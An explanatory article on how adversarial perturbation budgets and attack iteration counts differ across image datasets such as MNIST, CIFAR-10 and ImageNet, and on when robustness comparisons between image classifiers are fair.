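# Adversarial attack budgets on different image datasets: why they differ and when comparisons are fair

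## Attacks, their budgets and the values in use

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A person may not notice the change. The classifier is typically a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Thousands of papers propose adversarial attacks or defences against them.

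Most work on adversarial attacks uses a few public image datasets, and how much researchers let an attacker change an image depends heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual limit lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. The limit is about 3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and about 1.6% on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Scores on MNIST and ImageNet therefore measure resistance to attacks of very different sizes. Does anything about the datasets justify this gap, and how does it affect claims that one model, defence or dataset is more robust than another?

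### What the attacker may do

A computer stores an image as $n$ numbers, where $n$, the input dimension, is height times width times the number of colour channels. Image files hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so "ε = 8" in one paper and "ε = 8/255" (about 0.031) in another are the same limit.

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a list of $n$ changes, such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. The perturbation has to stay inside an allowed set, usually a ball of radius ε in some norm:

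- The ℓ∞ ball holds every δ whose largest single change is at most ε. The attacker may change all $n$ values at once.
- The ℓ2 ball holds every δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε, so a big change in a few places uses up the allowance that a faint change everywhere would need.
- The ℓ1 ball, less common, limits the sum of the absolute changes.

The perturbation budget, ε, can only be interpreted together with its norm, because 0.5 is a routine ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 but would be an enormous ℓ∞ budget. A threat model specifies the norm, the perturbation budget and the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the network's outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute network.

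*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard of the same name, defines robust accuracy as the fraction of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the allowed set. That set has thousands of dimensions, so nobody can search all of it, and the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the fraction of images that the classifier still gets right. This fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may find errors that this one missed.

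### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of both attack and defence. One ℓ∞ step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right)$$

where $S$ is the allowed set, θ stands for the network's weights and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attack proceeds like this:

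1. Start at a random point in the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the $n$ values, its sign tells the attacker whether raising or lowering that value will increase the loss.
3. Move every value by α in that direction.
4. Project ($\Pi$): pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid pixel range.
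5. Repeat from step 2.

PGD has three settings: the perturbation budget ε, the step size α and the number of steps $T$. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, explain that the raw gradient at the original image is usually too small to make efficient progress. An ℓ2 attack therefore rescales the gradient to length α, and its projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. The older Fast Gradient Sign Method is the one-step case of PGD, with α = ε.

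Adversarial training uses the attack as a source of training images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images PGD has just produced. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still starts from this objective, with an ℓ∞ budget. An adversarially trained model has therefore been trained with a specific perturbation budget, and researchers usually test it at that same value.

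### What each budget controls

Papers list ε and $T$ side by side, as if both measured how hard the attacker tries. They have different jobs.

The perturbation budget, ε, sets how large a change to the input the model must withstand. The ball for a larger ε contains the ball for a smaller one, so a model's true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows. Scores at 4/255 and 8/255 measure robustness to different budgets, so they can differ and both be correct.

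The iteration budget, $T$, affects how reliably an attack finds errors that exist within the ε limit. More steps improve the search but don't change the network's true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 and measured 50.0% accuracy against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20, so the shorter attack had missed some errors. A researcher can therefore pick any ε and report it, but $T$ has to be large enough that a longer search would hardly change the result.

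This separation has limits. The number of steps used in adversarial training affects which images the network learns from, and so changes the model itself. Some attackers are also limited by effort, such as one who pays for each query to a commercial system, and for them the threat model should include the number of steps or queries. Mądry and colleagues point to cryptography, where the definition of security includes a bound on the adversary's computation.

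The three PGD settings also constrain one another. $T$ steps of size α can change a value by at most $T\alpha$, so an attack that starts from the original image can reach the edge of the ball only if $T\alpha$ is at least ε. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, a total of 0.4 for a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of 2, a total of 14 for a budget of 8. The two step sizes are close on a common scale (0.01 and 0.008), but the MNIST budget is almost ten times as large, which probably explains most of the difference between 40 steps and 7. Other papers fix the ratio of $T\alpha$ to ε. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) keeps 40 steps and scales the step size with the budget, so that the total is always 2ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) fixes the step size and scales the number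 of steps with the budget, for a total of 2.5ε.

### The datasets and their usual budgets

Six datasets account for most of the results:

- MNIST: handwritten digits, 28×28 greyscale, 10 classes, $n$ = 784.
- Fashion-MNIST: clothes, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST, 10 classes.
- SVHN: digits from photographs of house numbers, 32×32 colour, 10 classes, $n$ = 3,072.
- CIFAR-10: photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32 colour, 10 classes, $n$ = 3,072.
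- CIFAR-100: photographs in the same format as CIFAR-10, 100 classes.
- ImageNet: over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which most networks take in at about 224×224 in colour, $n$ = 150,528.

The main ℓ∞ budgets and the PGD settings in the table for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from Mądry and colleagues, and the larger ℓ2 budgets appear in Maini and colleagues. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) lists the smaller alternatives as equally familiar. The ImageNet attack settings come from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019).

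| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | PGD steps and step size | Budget on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3; also 0.1 | 2.0; also 0.3 | 40 steps of 0.01 | no leaderboard |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255; also 2/255, 4/255 | 0.5; also 0.1 | 7 steps of 2/255 in training, 20 in testing | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 | – | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255; also 2/255, 8/255 | – | 10 or 50 steps of 1/255 in testing | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

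The RobustBench column follows the paper by Croce and colleagues. In May 2026, RobustBench's library page still gave 8/255 as the budget for its example CIFAR-10 model. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack instead of plain PGD. AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks whose gradient steps adjust in size automatically, so users don't have to choose the step size α.

Whether MNIST budgets are larger than those for other datasets depends partly on the norm. Maini and colleagues trained single models against three kinds of attack at once, with budgets of 0.3 (ℓ∞), 2.0 (ℓ2) and 10 (ℓ1) on MNIST and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget is ten times the CIFAR-10 budget in ℓ∞, four times in ℓ2, and slightly smaller in ℓ1. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image, and spreading a change over more values affects each norm differently.

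### Where the values came from

Mądry and colleagues justify their set of allowed perturbations only in general terms, saying it should capture perceptual similarity between images. They call the ℓ∞ ball a natural choice that others had recently studied, and leave better notions of similarity to future research. They do not argue for the specific budgets of 0.3 on MNIST or 8 on CIFAR-10, but they do comment on two larger ones. They write that perturbations at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 on MNIST are big enough that they could confuse even a person. They also respond to somebody else's result of 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, pointing out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. This argument rules out ℓ∞ budgets above 0.5 on any dataset but doesn't help in choosing a smaller one.

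Some evidence suggests that 0.3 was also about the largest budget the training method could handle. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model*, researchers retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and could not train it successfully above 0.3. They found this understandable because the distortion at such budgets is visible. But visible distortion does not obviously explain the failure, since people can often read smudged digits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* attributes the limit partly to the initial weights and proposes a different initialisation to overcome it.

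ImageNet had no standard budget at first. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes early adversarial training on the dataset and recommends drawing a random ε for each training image, because networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only to that ε. By 2018, new attacks had reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet defences to below 1% at a budget of 2/255. *Adversarial Training for Free!* then reported 43% accuracy at 2/255, along with models for 4/255. This is an early use of 4/255 on ImageNet, though possibly not the first. The paper's only comment on the size of the budget is that robust models are difficult to train when ε is large.

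Later papers mostly copied the numbers to compare results. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports results for ImageNet models at 2/255 and 4/255 alongside the figures from *Adversarial Training for Free!*. The main ImageNet experiments in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) use 8/255, with extra runs at 2/255 and 4/255 to match earlier work. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) covers all three values, citing earlier papers as the reason. In its results, a ResNet-50 (a standard mid-sized network) trained with the 2019 method kept 48% accuracy against 50-step PGD at 2/255, 33% at 4/255 and 13% at 8/255. Accuracy at 8/255 was so low that methods were hard to tell apart, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at that budget. The ImageNet standard probably became 4/255 partly because the methods of the time scored neither very high nor very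 low there, although none of these papers gives this reason.

Croce and colleagues write that they took their budgets from the literature, and that these budgets are small enough that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere in the ball. This criterion limits how large a budget can be, but it doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 gets 8/255 rather than 6/255, or why ImageNet's budget is half of CIFAR-10's. Risse and colleagues looked for a more specific justification in the same year and knew of no reasons that anyone had given for the customary pairs of dataset and budget. Yet they found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 report results at only one budget.

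*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because even simple detectors identify AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at that budget. It also reports that gradient-based attacks appear to become easier to detect as resolution rises. Detectability is a different standard from label preservation, since a perturbed image of a cat can still look like a cat to a person and be easy for a detector to flag.

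### Budgets in a 2026 study

Researchers still set budgets dataset by dataset. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks with kernel machines, which score a new image by its similarity to each training image. For adversarial training on all ten classes, it uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and 24/255 on QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST with additional test digits). It gives no reason for these values.

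All three datasets consist of 28×28 greyscale images in ten classes, so image format cannot explain the different budgets. The values also don't closely follow earlier custom. QMNIST's 24/255 is about 0.094, near the lower of the two MNIST conventions and under a third of the higher one. For Fashion-MNIST, Risse and colleagues had tested a model with a training budget of 0.1, roughly three times the 8/255 that Yadav and colleagues chose. The ℓ∞ budget triples from Fashion-MNIST to QMNIST, but the ℓ2 training budget in the 2026 study is 1 on every dataset.

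The budgets change again for binary classification. The study trains neural networks at 12/255 on Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST. It uses the same budgets for kernel machines except on KMNIST, where it trains them at 20/255, so the two kinds of model it compares there had different training budgets.

Test budgets are more uniform than training budgets. In the ten-class experiments, Yadav and colleagues attack every model at the same series of ℓ∞ budgets, from 0 to 55/255. Their fixed-length PGD attack takes 100 steps of ε/10, so the steps add up to ten times the budget. Differences in training still affect the comparison. On KMNIST at 40/255, a kernel machine without adversarial training has 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet, a small convolutional network. But the LeNet was trained at 16/255, and the attack was two and a half times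 that size. A larger training budget might have narrowed the gap.

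## How many iterations an attack needs

An ℓ∞ attack that starts at the original image needs at least ε/α steps, rounded up, to reach the edge of the ball. With the usual settings, that takes 30 of the 40 steps on MNIST, 4 of the 7 training steps on CIFAR-10, and 4 of the 10 or 50 steps on ImageNet. The gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from ε, because swapping their step sizes would raise MNIST to 39 steps and leave CIFAR-10 at 4.

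With a random start, a pixel value may begin at one limit and have to finish at the other, which takes 2ε/α steps. That is 60 steps on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, more than the usual 40 and 7. Few MNIST pixels have to move that far, though, because most are pure black or white and can change in only one direction.

Setting the step size as a fraction of the budget removes the difference between datasets in how many steps an attack needs to reach the edge of the allowed region. With steps of ε/10, an ℓ∞ attack can reach it in ten steps whether the budget is 0.3 or 8/255. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested PGD with steps of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75 on three MNIST models and three CIFAR-10 models, plotting robust accuracy over 150 steps. On average across both datasets, the best step sizes were ε/10 for ℓ∞, ε/4 for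 ℓ2 and ε/2 for ℓ1.

### From the edge of the ball to an error

PGD takes many steps because a real network's loss is not a linear function of the image. If it were, the best direction for each pixel value would be the same everywhere in the ball, and one step of size ε would solve the attacker's problem exactly. In practice, the gradient for one value can change sign after other values have moved, so the attack may have to reverse changes that it has already pushed to the limit. It can also get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than somewhere else in the ball. More steps help with the sign changes, but escaping a local maximum usually takes a new starting point.

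In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say as a rule of thumb that the number of steps an attack needs generally rises in proportion to the allowed distortion and falls in proportion to the step size. They add that dataset complexity is "often related", but they don't define complexity or estimate how large its effect is. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, an attack could reach the edge of the allowed region in eight steps, but they say white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. (They may mean the smaller number for CIFAR-10 and the larger for ImageNet.) They also cite work in which a million steps proved necessary.

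Most successful attacks succeed much sooner. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked 12 defended models from RobustBench at the leaderboard's budgets, with steps of ε/4 and a cap of 1,000 steps per image. They stopped attacking an image once the model misclassified it or the perturbation returned to an earlier value. Stopping at a repeated value doesn't weaken the attack. PGD with a fixed step size chooses each step from the current point alone, so once it revisits a point, it will repeat the same loop forever.

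| Dataset | Models | ℓ∞ budget | Median steps, images that fell | Mean steps, images that fell | Mean steps before stopping, images that held | Gradient steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 4/255 | 3 | 3.6–3.9 | 81–583 | 42–92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 8/255 | 2–3 | 3.0–8.0 | 37–983 | 2–96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | 3 | 3.2–4.8 | 35–542 | 46–96% |

The ranges run from the lowest model to the highest. On every model, at least half of the successful attacks succeeded within three steps. Three steps of ε/4 from the original image can change each value by at most three quarters of the budget, so these attacks succeeded before reaching the budget's limit. An undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 had the same median of three steps. A defence evidently reduces the number of successful attacks, but it doesn't necessarily make them take more steps.

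The number of steps an attack needs has a long tail across images. Doldo and colleagues write that some images need thousands of steps, although the cap in these runs was 1,000. Nobody can tell in advance which images those are, so without early stopping a careful evaluation uses nearly all its computation on images that the attack never breaks. For one ImageNet model, the two checks cut the work from 29.1 million gradient steps to 2.7 million and left robust accuracy unchanged at 58.15%.

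For images that PGD failed to get misclassified, the number of steps before stopping varied more within a dataset than between datasets. PGD began repeating its search after an average of 35 steps on one CIFAR-10 model and ran for an average of 542 on another. Four of the five ImageNet models averaged between 81 and 98 steps, and the fifth averaged 583. These figures mostly count the steps until the search repeats itself, not the steps needed to find an error, but they still give reason to doubt that any dataset has a single step count that would suit all its models.

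In a typical loop, the nearest misclassified point lies just outside the ball of allowed perturbations. A step towards it leaves the ball, the projection pulls the perturbation back to the edge, and the next gradient step moves it to the other side of that point. The attack then alternates between two positions on the edge. Loops of four or more positions were much more common on the two CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet.

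### Budgets where robustness is about to collapse

The images that need a long search are probably those whose minimum adversarial distance is only slightly smaller than ε, since only a small part of the ball then contains errors. Results from Croce and Hein fit this explanation. They attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with 150 steps of PGD, first from a single random start and then from 100. The extra starts lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 93.7% at a budget of 0.2, from 91.3% to 87.6% at 0.3, and from 32.1% to 13.8% at 0.35. The gain was largest where accuracy drops steeply as the budget grows. With 100 starts, accuracy fell from 64.7% at 0.325 to 13.8% at 0.35.

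Extra starts mattered less on the other datasets. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, using 100 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 30.5% to 29.6%. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, ten starts at 4/255 gave the same 45.4% accuracy as one. At these commonly used budgets, a single start is good enough for two of the networks but overstates the accuracy of the MNIST network by almost four points. The datasets may not be the cause of this difference, because the networks differ in architecture and each budget falls at a different point on its network's robustness curve.

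### What the doubling test can miss

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve levels off. As a quick check, they suggest doubling the number of steps. If success doesn't rise, the original number was probably enough. They see little reason to limit the number of steps, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Doldo and colleagues ran the early-stopping attack on seven CIFAR models with caps of 500 and 1,000 steps. The higher cap never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.09 percentage points, so 500 steps would easily pass a doubling test. But PGD can evidently stop improving before finding all of a model's errors. Their PGD scores differed from RobustBench's, which come from a stronger set of attacks, by up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, four of the five scores were within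 a point.

The doubling test shows whether a search has stalled, but a search can stall before finding adversarial examples that exist. An attack caught in a loop always passes the test because its extra steps repeat the old ones. More starting points may not help either. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with an ℓ1 budget of 12.5 against their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 34.0% with one start and 33.9% with 100. Their own attack, FAB, lowered it to 8.7%, so the PGD scores were about 25 points too high even though they had barely changed with more starts.

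Gradient masking is the best-known reason for a false plateau. PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x f_j(x) - \nabla_x f_y(x)$$

where $f_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$. If the network is so confident that the computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, the two terms cancel and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and a thousand steps achieve no more than one. Errors may still exist a short distance away.

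Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 defence that Pang and colleagues had proposed. At 8/255, PGD left the network with 90.2% accuracy, whether its steps were ε/10 or ε/2. They then divided the network's scores by a million. This doesn't change the network's answers, since the highest score remains the highest, but it stops the probabilities from rounding to 0 and 1. The same attack then reduced accuracy to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

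Adversarially trained MNIST models are a notorious case. The next table shows the accuracy of the same MNIST network under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets that Maini and colleagues used. PGD took 150 steps from each starting point.

| Budget on MNIST | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 91.3% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| ℓ2, 2.0 | 77.8% | 57.8% | 0.2% |
| ℓ1, 10 | 80.2% | 70.3% | 2.4% |

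In ℓ∞, the norm used in training, the two attacks roughly agree. In ℓ2, PGD with 100 starts took 15,000 steps per image and still failed on more than half the images, although a successful attack exists for almost all of them. Croce and Hein attribute the failure to gradient masking, which Tramèr and Boneh had already reported for MNIST models of this type. Accuracy kept falling as the number of starts grew, which was a warning sign. The network's ℓ∞ score at 0.3 may well be sound, but a large PGD step count is little evidence of its robustness in the other two norms.

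Carlini and colleagues list several checks that can expose a false plateau. One is to run an attack that doesn't use gradients. Such an attack has less information than PGD, so it should do worse, and if it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Another is to make adversarial images on a similar undefended network and test them on the defended one. They also suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, and raising ε until accuracy falls to zero, which must happen eventually if the attack works.

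### Attacks that set their own step size

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, avoids the choice of α altogether. It also has a different target from PGD. Where PGD looks for any error within a fixed budget, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that produces one:

1. Approximate the classifier near the current point by a linear function, and find the closest boundary with another class.
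2. Project both the current point and the original image onto that boundary, and take a weighted average of the two results. Including the original keeps the search from drifting away from it.
3. Overshoot slightly, to help cross the real boundary.
4. If the label has changed, record the distance, move a tenth of the way back to the original image and continue from there.

FAB sets the length of each step geometrically and uses only the direction of the gradients, so multiplying all the network's scores by a constant has no effect on it. It estimates the minimum adversarial distance for every image, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budgets, with 100 starts each, PGD took 31,900 seconds and FAB took 12,093.

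Steps of different attacks also require different amounts of computation. A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a FAB step takes an extra forward pass. Croce and Hein therefore compared 150 steps of PGD with 100 of FAB, and plotted their step-by-step curves for MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the number of passes. FAB usually gave good results within a few steps, often sooner than PGD, though a longer run sometimes lowered accuracy significantly. On Restricted ImageNet, however, PGD found the lowest accuracy in 13 of 15 ℓ∞ tests.

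AutoAttack includes both FAB and APGD. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. It starts with large steps, then takes smaller ones so that the search can settle on a peak that fixed steps would keep jumping over. APGD also uses momentum, so each step keeps some of the direction of the previous one, which can break the loops that trap plain PGD.

Whether APGD is stronger than well-run PGD is unclear. Its developers reported that it was, but Doldo and colleagues found otherwise on five of seven CIFAR models. They gave APGD 500 steps, divided among five starts, and PGD a single run of up to 500. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 70.1% under APGD and 59.1% under PGD. Such large gaps between two attacks on the same loss are surprising, and a set-up problem could have caused some of them, so the result needs replication. It doesn't show that AutoAttack as a whole is weak,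 since AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all its attacks fail.

### When the budget is a number of queries

A black-box attacker who sees the class scores can estimate the gradient one component at a time, by raising an input value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the losses. Each component takes two queries, so a gradient with $n$ components takes $2n$: 1,568 on MNIST, 6,144 on CIFAR-10 and 301,056 on ImageNet. A white-box attacker gets all the components from one backward pass, whatever the size of the image. Reproducing ten steps of white-box PGD on ImageNet with these queries would take about three million of them.

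Testing random directions takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate of the gradient. If the attacker measures the slope along $m$ random perpendicular directions for an image with $n$ input values, the estimate captures on average $m/n$ of the gradient's squared length. With 100 directions, that is about 13% on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.07% on ImageNet. The same query limit therefore gives a much worse estimate on larger images. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries than white-box attacks take steps, and that more than 100,000 queries is not abnormal. Attackers who see only the predicted label need even more queries.

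Black-box attacks can avoid the dependence on $n$ by searching a smaller space. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image by the full budget. TREMBA uses substitute networks to learn a compact code for perturbations, then searches over that code. BASES attacks a group of substitute networks together and uses the target's outputs only to adjust each substitute's weight. With ten substitutes, it tunes ten numbers instead of 150,528.

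Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested whether more iterations make such attacks more successful on ImageNet. Their targets were two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They multiplied the number of steps by five for nine transfer attacks, which build the perturbation on a substitute network and then try it on the target. No attack's success rate against the adversarially trained network rose by more than about 3 percentage points. MI-FGSM, a version of PGD with momentum, was typical, rising from 10.5% to 12.7%.

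Djilani and colleagues doubled the number of queries for BASES and TREMBA. The success rate rose only from 13.8% to 14.1% for BASES, but from 32.7% to 37.8% for TREMBA. The paper calls the effect of extra queries negligible, which is fair for BASES, but TREMBA's gain of five points suggests that it had not converged. These success rates were probably measured at a perturbation budget above 4/255, because at 4/255 every attack stayed below 17% against this network.

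The adversarially trained network may still have many errors left to find, despite the small gains. Extra steps in a transfer attack fit the perturbation more closely to the substitute, which may not help against the target. In another experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, MI-FGSM succeeded on 1.7% of images and Square Attack on 16.1%, while AutoAttack, with white-box access, succeeded on 43.8%. A better substitute can also help more than a longer search. Against one of the strongest ImageNet defences, the success rate of a transfer attack named GHOST rose from 0.5% to 8.2% when the substitute was a robust model. Under any of these attacks, a network's measured accuracy can level off far above its true robust accuracy.

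### Equal steps or equal convergence

Some comparisons call for equal iteration budgets. *AttackBench* (2024) tests 102 gradient-based attacks on the same models and data with the same computational budget. It ranks them by "optimality", or how close each attack comes to the smallest perturbations found by any of them. An equal budget makes sense here because the goal is to find which attack best uses a given amount of computation. *AttackBench* also found five programming errors in published attack code, and inconsistent results from different implementations of the same attack. Two papers that both report "PGD, 50 steps" may therefore not have run equally strong attacks.

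When an attack is used to compare models or datasets, its error should be equally small on each. Running the attack to convergence achieves this better than using the same number of steps. Seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 0.055, which is well over the CIFAR-10 budget but less than a fifth of the MNIST budget of 0.3. To reach convergence on each dataset, the evaluator sets the step size as a fraction of ε, adds steps and starting points until robust accuracy stops falling, and then checks the plateau with an attack of a different design. The comparison is fairer this way even if one model needs 50 steps and another needs 1,000. The exception is when the threat model itself limits the number of queries, in which case that limit applies.

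## What one budget means at different image sizes and in different norms

Running every attack to convergence makes scores reliable at a given ε, but the same ε can still allow very different changes on different datasets, because image size affects each norm differently.

### From a limit per value to a total length

If no value changes by more than ε, the $n$ squared changes add up to at most $n\varepsilon^2$. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation is the square root of that sum:

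$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

An attacker reaches this maximum by changing every value by exactly ε. This is possible whenever ε is at most 0.5, because a value between 0 and 1 can move at least 0.5 in one direction. The same change also gives the maximum ℓ1 length, $n\varepsilon$.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
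|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension, $n$ | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Maximum ℓ2 length, $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ | 8.4 | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Maximum ℓ1 length, $n\varepsilon$ | 235 | 96 | 2,361 |

The ranking of the datasets by perturbation size depends on the norm. MNIST's ℓ∞ budget is 19 times ImageNet's, but the largest perturbation it allows is only 1.4 times as large in ℓ2. In ℓ1, ImageNet's largest perturbation is ten times as large as MNIST's. CIFAR-10 ranks second in ℓ∞ and last in ℓ2 and ℓ1.

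The budgets in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) show a similar reversal. The ℓ∞ budget is about three times larger on CIFAR-10 (4/255) than on Restricted ImageNet (0.005), while the ℓ2 budget is about three times smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.314 versus 1).

An ℓ2 budget equal to the maximum length $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ is looser than the ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$ it is derived from. On MNIST, an ℓ2 budget of 8.4 would cover every perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows, but it would also let the attacker turn 70 black pixels white. The more usual ℓ2 budget of 2.0 and the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 each allow perturbations that the other forbids. The ℓ2 budget allows the attacker to reverse four pixels completely, while the ℓ∞ budget allows a moderate change to every pixel at once.

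A model can therefore resist long perturbations in one norm and fail against short ones in another. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, kept quite good accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. The FAB attack later overturned this result by reducing accuracy to 0.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. That is less than a quarter of the ℓ2 length of 8.4 that the training budget allows.

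Other conversions give a length below the maximum. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses ℓ2 budgets of 1.58, 3.16 and 4.74 on MNIST. These equal $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/\pi}$, about 56% of the maximum length, for ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The same formula gives the paper's CIFAR-10 budgets from 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Choosing an ℓ2 ball with the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball gives about 48% of the maximum, or 4.1 on MNIST, 0.84 on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet. The usual ℓ2 budgets are 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0, so no single factor converts the usual ℓ∞ budgets to the usual ℓ2 budgets.

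### From an ℓ2 budget to a change per value

The well-established ℓ2 budgets are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. Croce and Hein tested models at these budgets in the paper that introduced AutoAttack, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Scionis, Melis and colleagues still use both as reference budgets in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026).

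MNIST has no equally settled value. Maini and colleagues used 2.0, while *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used 1.5. Yadav and colleagues trained with a budget of 1 on QMNIST and the other two MNIST-like datasets in their study, and tested the ten-class models at budgets up to 6.

Dividing an ℓ2 budget by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the RMS perturbation, which is the change to each value if the attacker spreads the budget evenly. The RMS perturbation is about 18/255 on MNIST, 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0/255 on ImageNet. ImageNet's ℓ2 budget is six times CIFAR-10's, but its RMS perturbation is slightly smaller.

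Moving a budget to another dataset without this adjustment can make a test useless. *SDM* (2026) reports that APGD's success rate against one CIFAR-10 defence was 36.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 98.9% at 2.0 and 99.99% at 3.0, the usual budget for ImageNet. At that same budget, the ImageNet network in the AutoAttack paper still had 28.3% accuracy, down from 55.3% without an attack.

The opposite mistake makes an attack too weak. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) used CIFAR budgets of 12 (ℓ1), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 0.03 (ℓ∞), and halved all three for ImageNet. It cites RobustBench's settings, but RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard only has an ℓ∞ budget. Halving the ℓ∞ budget halves the change per value, but halving the ℓ2 budget while $n$ grows 49-fold divides the change per value by 14, to about 0.16/255.

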